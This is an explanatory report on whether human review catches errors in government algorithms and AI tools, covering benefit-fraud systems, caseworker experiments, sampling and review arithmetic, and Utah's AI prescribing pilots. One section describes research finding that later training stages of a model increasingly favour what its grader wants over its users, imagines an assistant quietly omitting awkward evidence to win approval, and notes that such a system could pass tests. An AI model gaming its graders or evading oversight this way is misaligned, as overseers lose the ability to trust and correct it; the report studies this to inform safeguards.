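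Robodebt was a division sum, not AI, and it did worse than the staff work it replaced. It therefore can't refute Huq, who would deny that it was well-calibrated. It also did exactly what officials had set it up to do, rather than pursuing aims of its own. It supports the arguments for answerable officials and for hearing objections, because its fault was legal and no measure of computing performance would have exposed it. But it also shows the risk of relying on the people in charge, since ministers and senior officials controlled the system throughout and several had reason to know what was wrong with it.

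### Choices that accuracy doesn't settle

A city could use the bail study's model to cut missed hearings by about a quarter, to keep about two-fifths of the jailed defendants out of jail, or to do some of each. The model can't determine which of these is best, because that depends on how bad it is to jail a person who would have come back to court. The choice of what to predict raises the same difficulty. New York's law focused on whether defendants would return, but a judge may also care about violence, or about a defendant who would lose a job and a home after a week in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges might have such aims, in which case some of the judges' apparent mistakes weren't mistakes.

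Benefit decisions involve similar choices. Suppose officials review only refusals, and they correct wrongful refusals for 100 families but also approve payments to 150 people who don't qualify. The total number of errors rises, but many people would still think the review worthwhile, because a family without rent money is worse off than a treasury that has overpaid. Huq objects that money paid to an undeserving claimant could have gone to a needy one. That is true of schemes with a fixed budget or a limited stock, such as public housing, but many benefits go to everyone who qualifies.

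Somebody also has to decide which inequality in error between groups matters most. When groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, an imperfect model generally can't equalise every common measure of error between them, as Huq notes. Replacing the model with officials doesn't avoid the problem, because their decisions generally can't equalise every measure either, even if nobody calculates their error rates.

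More accurate predictions ease these trade-offs by leaving fewer errors to distribute, but the people who have to defend the distribution in public should still choose it. They can usually do so once for the whole system, by setting and publishing a threshold. It would be arbitrary for a caseworker to change the threshold from one claimant to the next.

Some laws, however, call for a value judgment about each person, such as whether repayment would cause undue hardship. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that those who want to replace flawed humans with machines overlook. Huq also holds that decisions with an ethical component should not be left to machines. In 2020 this was partly a point about technology, and that part is now dated. Current models can write a competent argument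 on either side of a hardship case, but that ability doesn't give them the authority to decide it.

### Whether the system pursues what its users intend

The discussion so far has assumed that the system is doing the right task and sometimes fails at it. A more capable system might do something else while appearing to succeed. An ordinary fraud model has no intentions, but its designers can give it the wrong target. The Dutch model learned to predict which applications staff would correct, and those weren't necessarily the ones that were wrong.

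General-purpose models raise a harder problem, because developers train them partly by rewarding outputs that a grader approves, and the grader may approve outputs that users don't want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

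An experiment on specially prepared models doesn't show that an assistant in a benefits office would behave this way. But such an assistant might, for example, learn to leave out awkward evidence if its summaries earned approval for being quick to sign off, and a caseworker reading one would see nothing wrong with it.

Good test results are weaker evidence against this worry than against ordinary error, because a system that aimed to satisfy its testers would also score well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, considers that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, the worry may grow as systems become more capable.

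Having an official approve each output is a weak defence here because the dangerous outputs are the ones that look fine. Agencies would do better to restrict what the system can reach, test it in ways it can't distinguish from ordinary work, and keep the ability to switch it off.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 AI companies argued in public about a much larger version of the same question. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reported reasoning is close to the accuracy argument: if AI has been shown to cure disease or avert disasters more reliably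 than people can, withholding control from it would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong.

The report also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Executives at rival companies took the other side. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to have agency over the future.

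Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. In his view, neither efficiency nor security justifies giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build more powerful AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post didn't address his previous remarks.

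As Castro suggests, the two sides may be closer than they sound, since all these companies sell products that automate more and more work. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and his earlier remarks are partly consistent with it, but it doesn't settle the cases that matter most to a government agency. A system could decide a benefit claim from start to finish, yet deciding one is also a small act of governing. If the arguments above are right, a tool could do most of the work, but people would still have to choose its rules, answer for them and hear objections.

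The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, entered the debate on 30 November. Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
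- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believes that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but "remain[s] highly uncertain" about this (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

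Britain's own Data (Use and Access) Act generally lets organisations leave significant decisions to a machine. The call for control is compatible with the Act if control means being able to understand, correct and stop a system, rather than deciding every case. The first guardrail then depends on whether people can tell when a system is going wrong, which is hardest when it is usually right.

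## Does human review catch the errors of AI systems?

As the example of the 100,000 benefit claims showed, officials who check an accurate tool can spoil more decisions than they fix. Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on the system's error rate (e), the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers correct (d), and the share of its right outputs that they spoil (f). On average, reviewers remove e × d errors per case and add (1 − e) × f. Review therefore leaves fewer errors only when

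e > f / (d + f)

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly change 3% of right ones. Review then reduces total errors only if the tool's error rate is above 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. If a tool decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 10% of them wrong, reviewers correct 600 decisions and introduce 270 errors, so there are 330 fewer errors overall. If it gets only 2% wrong, they correct 120 and introduce 294, which leaves 174 more errors than having no review.

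In this example, review can still be worthwhile at 2% if each error it corrects matters at least 2.5 times as much as each correct decision it spoils (294 / 120 = 2.45). That is plausible when officials review only refusals, where a correction can restore money a family needs for rent, but much less plausible when they review approvals.

As a system improves, the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change (f) comes to matter far more than the share of wrong outputs they correct (d). At an error rate of 2%, there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so lowering f by one percentage point prevents as many errors as raising d by 49 points. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, which lowers d, but not the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice and so raise f.

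The reviewers' catch rate, d, is also hard to measure when a system makes few errors. A tool with a 2% error rate produces only about 20 wrong outputs in 1,000 carefully checked cases. If reviewers caught 12 of those, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, run in Los Angeles in 2025. In it, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations took a multiple-choice test on the rules of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The 45 questions were deliberately difficult and covered the kinds of mistake that auditors find in real SNAP cases. Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere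 from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers who answered alone got 49% of questions right. Those with a poor chatbot (53–73% accurate) got 57% right, those with a medium one (80–93%) got 73%, and those with a very good one (96–100%) got 76%. The chatbots clearly helped, but caseworkers with the medium and very good ones were less accurate than the chatbots themselves. Caseworkers who copied every suggestion from a very good chatbot would have got almost everything right.

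On 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so d and f can be estimated. In the table below, d is the share of wrong suggestions after which caseworkers still gave the right answer, and f is the share of correct suggestions after which they gave a wrong one. The last column applies the break-even formula to the results.

| Questions | Right when alone | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Break-even error rate |
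|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 33% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 48% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 71% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 59% |

On these questions, then, the caseworkers' judgment would have improved on the chatbot only if the chatbot had been wrong more than about 59% of the time. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut caseworkers' accuracy from three in four to less than one in three. The results also suggest that human review may work less well for better systems. Those systems presumably make fewer mistakes on easy questions, and caseworkers caught the fewest errors and rejected the most correct suggestions on hard ones.

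The 59% figure is not an estimate for a benefits office, because the caseworkers were answering questions rather than approving or rejecting a system's decisions. The researchers had also asked them not to look anything up. The caseworkers help clients with a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% called themselves very familiar with the material. An eligibility official who works on SNAP all day and has the manual open would probably do much better.

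The quality of review matters a great deal because current models still make many mistakes on SNAP questions. Claude Opus 5, the leading model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, got 76.93% of the test's 459 SNAP questions right. At an error rate of about 23%, reviewers who correct 60% of wrong answers and spoil 3% of right ones would remove a net 1,149 errors from 10,000 answers. Reviewers who performed like the Los Angeles caseworkers did on the 35 questions would add about 1,660 errors. Vals AI reasonably concludes that models aren't yet accurate enough to answer SNAP questions unsupervised, but that doesn't mean every supervisor would improve the answers.

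### Helping staff is not the same as catching errors

Experiments on other tasks mostly show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. They measured performance differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

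These averages cover very different tasks, and "performance" includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models it covers are probably older than those agencies can buy now. Still, an earlier analysis by the same researchers, based on almost entirely different studies, found similar results.

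*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than AI, but it did worse than AI alone by 0.54 when AI was better.

In one set of experiments, participants used the same interface, with an AI that was 73% accurate, to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. People alone got 55% of the hotel reviews right, and with the AI they got 69%, four points worse than the AI alone. With the birds, people alone got 81% right, and with the AI they got 90%. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference must come from how well people could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest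 that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

This is a problem for human oversight of systems that outperform staff, because an agency can't assume that a skilled official using a more accurate tool will do better than the tool alone. But it doesn't show that review of such systems always fails, since staff may still do better in some kinds of case.

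An agency could also easily miss the problem if it only compared how people do with and without the AI. People did better with the AI in both the hotel and the bird tasks, so the agency would judge both arrangements a success. To find out whether review catches errors, it has to compare the reviewed decisions with those the tool would have made alone.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

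Early studies of automation bias in aircraft cockpits distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a pilot misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a pilot acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it. A benefits official could make the first kind of error by missing an obvious mistake in an unflagged claim, and the second by stopping a payment because of a wrong flag.

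The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, although its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the users are. However, people don't necessarily defer to machines. In an experiment with 1,592 members of the US public and a group of West Point cadets, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These seem to be shares of all trials, not only those with incorrect advice, so they don't show what share of the incorrect advice people caught. The cadets' training and experience may have protected them from bad advice, but didn't seem to make them more willing to accept good advice.

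An AI system's advice can also influence people who resist it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people, and their performance in a task determined what the professionals earned. One group of professionals decided alone, another had advice from a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that didn't.

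The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as often as the other group followed the fair AI. Neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, still changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

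Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either AI. The term accurately describes how often they agreed with the AI, but their low rate of agreement did not prevent discrimination. A regulator who saw only that these overseers often overrode the system might have thought they were doing their job.

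The experiment also shows a limit of counting errors. The generic models predicted applicants' performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair models, though the researchers didn't test them on new data. An overseer who aimed only to make fewer mistakes would have had a reason to follow the discriminatory system. The break-even formula therefore needs to count unlawful discrimination as an error, even when discriminating makes predictions more accurate.

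The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is notable because the Lab is part of the Commission, which proposed the AI Act, and Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights.

Reviewers may also trust an AI more when its output matches what they already think. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments on algorithmic advice in public sector decisions, published by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in 2023, among the research on this selective reliance. If a fraud tool is biased against a group and the official who checks it shares that prejudice, the official is least likely to question the flags against that group, which most need checking.

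### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. The system decided some cases by itself, and staff took some part in others. The state later reviewed both groups, which allows a rare real-world comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement.

IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that the system made 40,195 fraud findings without human involvement, and 85% of them were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. These figures are consistent with WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), which reported that the agency had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases. The Associated Press (2017) had reported an earlier error rate of 93% for the automated cases, based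 on the 22,427 that the state had reviewed by then.

Human involvement may not explain why the error rate was about half as high, because nobody assigned the cases at random. If both groups had started with the same mix of flags, 85% of them false, staff would have had to throw out at least 86% of the false flags to reduce the false share to 44%, even if they kept every true one. That is a far higher catch rate than the Los Angeles caseworkers achieved, and it is hard to reconcile with the agency's nearly 10,000 false findings in cases where staff were involved. The cases that staff handled probably differed from the start. The review also covered only people who hadn't appealed.

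In May 2017, when the state had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave the reasons for the reversals. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and treated the result as proof of work in weeks when the claimant had reported none. This is essentially the mistake behind Australia's Robodebt, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

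Staff were unlikely to catch the averaging error because averaging was the agency's own practice, so an attentive employee who followed it would have confirmed the false finding. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which were often hard to obtain. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have broken the rules, but the agency had penalised them for fraud without the evidence to prove it.

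### Call screeners who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

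The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed some wrong data into the tool, such as a zero where a family had a history, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and examined decisions on 11,802 cases from before and after the launch.

Staff decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, which shows that staff were using it. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, because when social workers visited the families, more than half of the under-scored cases led to services, compared with 15% of the others.

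Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had marked as mandatory by mistake, a somewhat lower rate than the 66% for all cases it marked as mandatory. Some of those investigations may have been justified for reasons the tool didn't consider. In a fraud tool, however, scores that are too high are the more worrying error, because a false flag can stop a family's money.

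This study deserves considerable weight because De-Arteaga and colleagues observed trained staff making real decisions with serious consequences. They couldn't test what caused the result, but they suggest some likely causes. Staff had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people hired later might not do as well.

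The kind of error probably mattered too. Anyone who opens the file can see that a low score doesn't reflect a family's long history, but it is much harder to notice that a model with accurate data has given slightly too much weight to one item. Allegheny's results are therefore good evidence that staff with access to the records can catch data faults, but weaker evidence that they can correct errors in how a model weighs accurate data.

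### Inattention, missing information and pressure

One of several reasons reviewers fail is that they stop paying attention. An official who checks forty files a day from a tool with a 2% error rate will see fewer than one wrong output a day on average. On many days it would be correct to approve every file, so doing so can easily become a habit.

But inattention doesn't seem to explain much of what happened in Los Angeles. About 37% of the caseworkers failed a check that required close reading, yet they weren't significantly less accurate than those who passed. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Caseworkers with a chatbot didn't hurry through the test either. Their median time per question was 37 seconds, compared with 38 for those without one.

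The caseworkers' main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones. How accurate they thought their chatbot was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it actually was. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Gosciak and colleagues suspect that many caseworkers who would have been right alone didn't trust their own knowledge enough to overrule the chatbot, in which case telling them to concentrate harder would achieve little.

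Reviewers also lack other information. In Michigan, the claimant or the employer had the evidence that would have cleared some people, but it was not in the file. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they received no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Without that feedback, even experienced officials cannot learn when to trust a tool.

Sometimes reviewers know that an output is wrong and accept it anyway. The 13 European professionals who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops saw themselves as representing their employer, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts fit what happened in Poland's employment service, where some managers discouraged overrides. Reviewers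 don't always give in to such pressure, though. Allegheny's staff left about a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated, even though each exception needed a supervisor's approval.

An agency can find out why its reviewers miss errors by changing one condition at a time for a sample of files. If reviewers catch more errors when they have more time, they were probably rushed or inattentive. If they improve only when they can see the original records or call the claimant, they lacked information. If they disagree with the tool in private but approve its outputs on the official form, they are under pressure to approve. None of these tests would have revealed the main fault in Michigan, where the agency's own rule was wrong.

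### The case against relying on review

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) is the best-known critique of human oversight as a policy. It surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three assume people can oversee algorithms, which the vast majority of the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

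The evidence predates today's language models, and much of it concerned policing and the courts. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in jail. In the terms used above, the police had a low d and the judges a high f. Green also notes that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Regulators have since described meaningful involvement in more detail than the surveyed policies did, but a clearer definition doesn't make reviewers better at it.

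Green sees a contradiction in having humans review algorithms. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them. If the algorithm is so unreliable that officials often have to override it, Green argues, the agency should improve it or stop using it. In *Loomis*, the court defended the use of a risk score partly on the ground that the sentence would have been the same without it. Green similarly objects that a score is pointless if it may never change a sentence.

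This argument is strong for very accurate and very inaccurate tools but weaker for those in between. Suppose staff alone get 12% of claims wrong and a tool gets 10% wrong. Reviewers who correct 60% of the tool's errors and spoil 3% of its right decisions would bring the error rate down to 6.7%, lower than staff or the tool alone, so the tool would be worth both using and checking. Green would presumably reply that real reviewers rarely perform that well, and the Los Angeles results support this. The Allegheny case, which Green mentions only briefly as an exception, suggests that reviewers sometimes can when they have good information of their own.

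Green also objects that requiring a human reviewer can make a bad system look safe and shift the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the people using it. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen the system. Before agencies use such a tool, Green would require them to produce evidence that their reviewers can do the job and to win public approval.

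## How can oversight work when the system is faster and more accurate than its overseers?

Even skilled reviewers can't protect the public if an agency has too few of them. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing and budget cuts. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using other software, to do the work and report back to staff. The agents would have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and the department would continuously monitor them and its networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of humans in the loop and drew a comparison with giving a gun to a child, where the person who hands it over remains responsible for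 what happens.

Both officials were talking mostly about security. Network monitoring can show that an agent opened a file it wasn't authorized to open, but not that an agent authorized to decide a claim decided it wrongly. Phogat is right that the agency stays responsible, but that doesn't give it more staff to check the decisions.

An agency that makes two million benefit decisions a year would need about 208 full-time reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year, to spend ten minutes on each decision. With only 20 reviewers, it could spend just under a minute on each. Such a review would probably fail the legal tests of real involvement, and the break-even calculation shows that it could easily add errors if the tool is accurate. It is better to give the 20 reviewers far fewer decisions, with enough time for each, and use other safeguards for the remaining cases.

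### Reviewing by uncertainty or stakes

One option is to review the decisions with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose a tool gets 2% of 100,000 decisions wrong, and half of those errors are among the 10,000 lowest-scoring decisions. If reviewers correct 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 3% of correct ones, reviewing those 10,000 removes 600 errors and adds 270. Reviewing the other 90,000 would also remove 600 errors, but it would add 2,670.

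This method misses errors that have high confidence scores. A tool that calculates debts by unlawfully averaging people's income will score those debts as highly as any others. The scores also need checking, because they are useful only if decisions with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

An agency can instead choose which decisions to review by their stakes, and have a person review every decision that would end a family's only income, however confident the tool is. This focuses effort where an error would do the most harm, but it misses small errors that affect many people, such as a benefit that is £5 a week too low. It also gives reviewers mostly difficult cases. The EDPS checklist suggests rotating staff between tasks and giving them "cool-down" periods after emotionally demanding decisions. Reviewers will probably defer to a highly confident system unless there is a documented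 way to settle disagreements with it, which the checklist also recommends.

### What a random sample can show

Checking a random sample of decisions is the easiest way to find out how often a tool is wrong, including when it is confident. But a sample with no errors doesn't show that the tool makes none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 300 randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. An agency that finds no errors in 300 decisions can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 20,000 wrong decisions in two million.

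If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately three divided by the sample size. An error-free sample of 3,000 lowers the limit to 0.1%, or 2,000 wrong decisions.

The calculation assumes that the people checking the sample notice every error. If they notice only 60%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%, or roughly 33,000 wrong decisions. To catch more errors, they need the original records, permission to call the claimant, and plenty of time. Spending two hours on each of the 300 files would take 600 hours, less than half of one person's working year.

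The sample's size matters much more than the share of decisions it covers. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. For two million decisions, that would mean checking 200,000 files, far more than the agency needs to estimate the overall error rate. For a small programme with 500 decisions, it would mean checking only 50, which could all be correct even if the tool got 5% of decisions wrong.

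Small groups need their own samples for the same reason. If seasonal workers make 5% of claims, a sample of 300 claims will include only about 15 of theirs. The tool could get all 15 right even if it got 18% of seasonal workers' claims wrong overall.

Sampling estimates the error rate but corrects very few errors. If 20,000 of the two million decisions are wrong, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them. The agency has to work out what caused those errors and search for other claims with the same problem. Sampling is also poor at catching rare but disastrous errors, since one that occurs once in 100,000 decisions will almost never turn up in the sample.

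### Testing the reviewers

Agencies also need to know whether their reviewers catch errors, but an accurate tool makes too few errors to test them. Agencies can solve this by planting test cases, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

The EDPS recommends regularly introducing artificial anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, as long as this doesn't harm anyone or impair their work. If an agency plants 200 wrong outputs over a year and reviewers catch 120, their true catch rate is probably between 53% and 67%, which is precise enough to act on. The agency should also plant correct outputs that look odd, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual.

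Planted cases test only for errors their designers thought of, and staff may learn to recognise them. The tests also take reviewers' time away from real claims, and the agency must ensure that an invented claimant never triggers a real payment or fraud investigation. Managers should tell staff that the tests exist and use the results mainly to improve working conditions. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will concentrate on spotting the tests.

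Another method is to have an official record a decision before seeing the tool's. Green cites experiments in which prompting people to make a preliminary decision improved their work with algorithms. Recording a decision first also makes an official useful even when they are less accurate than the tool.

Suppose the official gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, the tool gets 2% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 6.8% of claims, with the tool right on 4.9% and the official right on 1.9%, so nearly all of the tool's errors will show up as disagreements. But the official shouldn't settle these disagreements, because the tool is right in 72% of them. A second, more senior person should settle them, ideally without knowing which answer came from the tool.

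In practice, the official's and the tool's errors will often be related. A misleading document can lead both to the same wrong answer, and comparing their answers will not reveal the mistake. An official who knows that the tool's answer is coming may also make the first decision carelessly. The greatest drawback is that deciding a claim from scratch saves no time, so the method is best kept for random samples and the most serious decisions.

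### Limiting the damage

Limits on an agent's permissions work even if nobody notices an error, unlike the methods discussed so far. A benefits agency might let an agent read files, request documents and draft letters, but not let it stop a payment or change a claimant's bank details. Rojas's "minimal privileges" are well suited to preventing the kind of harm those last two actions could cause.

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent errors in the work it is still allowed to do. An agent that can only draft letters can still draft a misleading one, and a busy official may send it. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, so staff will ask for exceptions, and a series of reasonable exceptions can leave it with far more power than anyone intended. Whenever the agency adds a permission, it should review all of the agent's permissions together.

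Limits on volume matter too, because a fast system can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone finds it. Capping Robodebt at a few hundred cases until staff had fully examined the results would have slowed its expansion and made it less profitable, but might have exposed its problem while it was still small.

Agencies can also make a tool's actions easier to undo. For example, a tool could send notice that a payment will stop in four weeks instead of stopping it immediately. This gives the claimant time to object, but the agency may never recover some of the payments it makes in the meantime. The notice also doesn't help people who never receive it or don't understand it. Agencies should judge whether an action is reversible by its effect on people's lives, because a family may lose its home after three months of missed benefits even if the agency can easily repay the money.

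Finally, somebody must be able to suspend the system. Suspension can stop an error that affects everyone, which reviewers checking single files can't do. But it only works once someone has noticed the error. A tool that makes two million decisions a year around the clock makes about 14,000 of them between Friday evening and Monday morning, so the agency needs someone on call. It should also set triggers in advance that pause the tool automatically, such as a doubling of refusals in one day. False alarms will leave some claimants waiting, so the agency should test the triggers on past data.

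### Oversight that loosens in stages: Utah

Utah has tried reducing human review as evidence about a system builds up. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the regulator of the relevant profession agrees. In these pilots, private companies use the AI and the state regulates them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions for common, mostly chronic conditions. For the first 250 patients, doctors were to check each renewal before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would review every renewal afterwards. After that, they would review only 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement listed measures such as how often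 doctors agreed with the AI, but it set no pass marks.

A year later, the state let an AI from Nolla Health write *new* prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that doctors are involved in the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 afterwards, and then check a sample. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin.

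The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out stricter conditions for pilots of this kind. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment by the AI. The office wants this record "across hundreds of cases", which seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 prescriptions. In the final stage, doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The pilot returns to full human review if there is a severe adverse event.

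In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately because they worried that the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. They added that in the second stage clinicians would review refills soon after the AI issued them, and in the third they would review a random sample. These later checks offer less protection, because a patient may take the medicine before a clinician sees the refill, and in the third stage clinicians would never see most refills. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported in the pilot posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. If doctors caught them before the pharmacy acted, however, this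 doesn't show how well the AI would do alone.

The state has since fixed one weakness in the original terms, which would have let the AI complete its 250 checks mainly on allergy tablets and then renew blood thinners, also on its list, with no doctor checking first. Each group of medications now has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve before the AI can renew them without that check.

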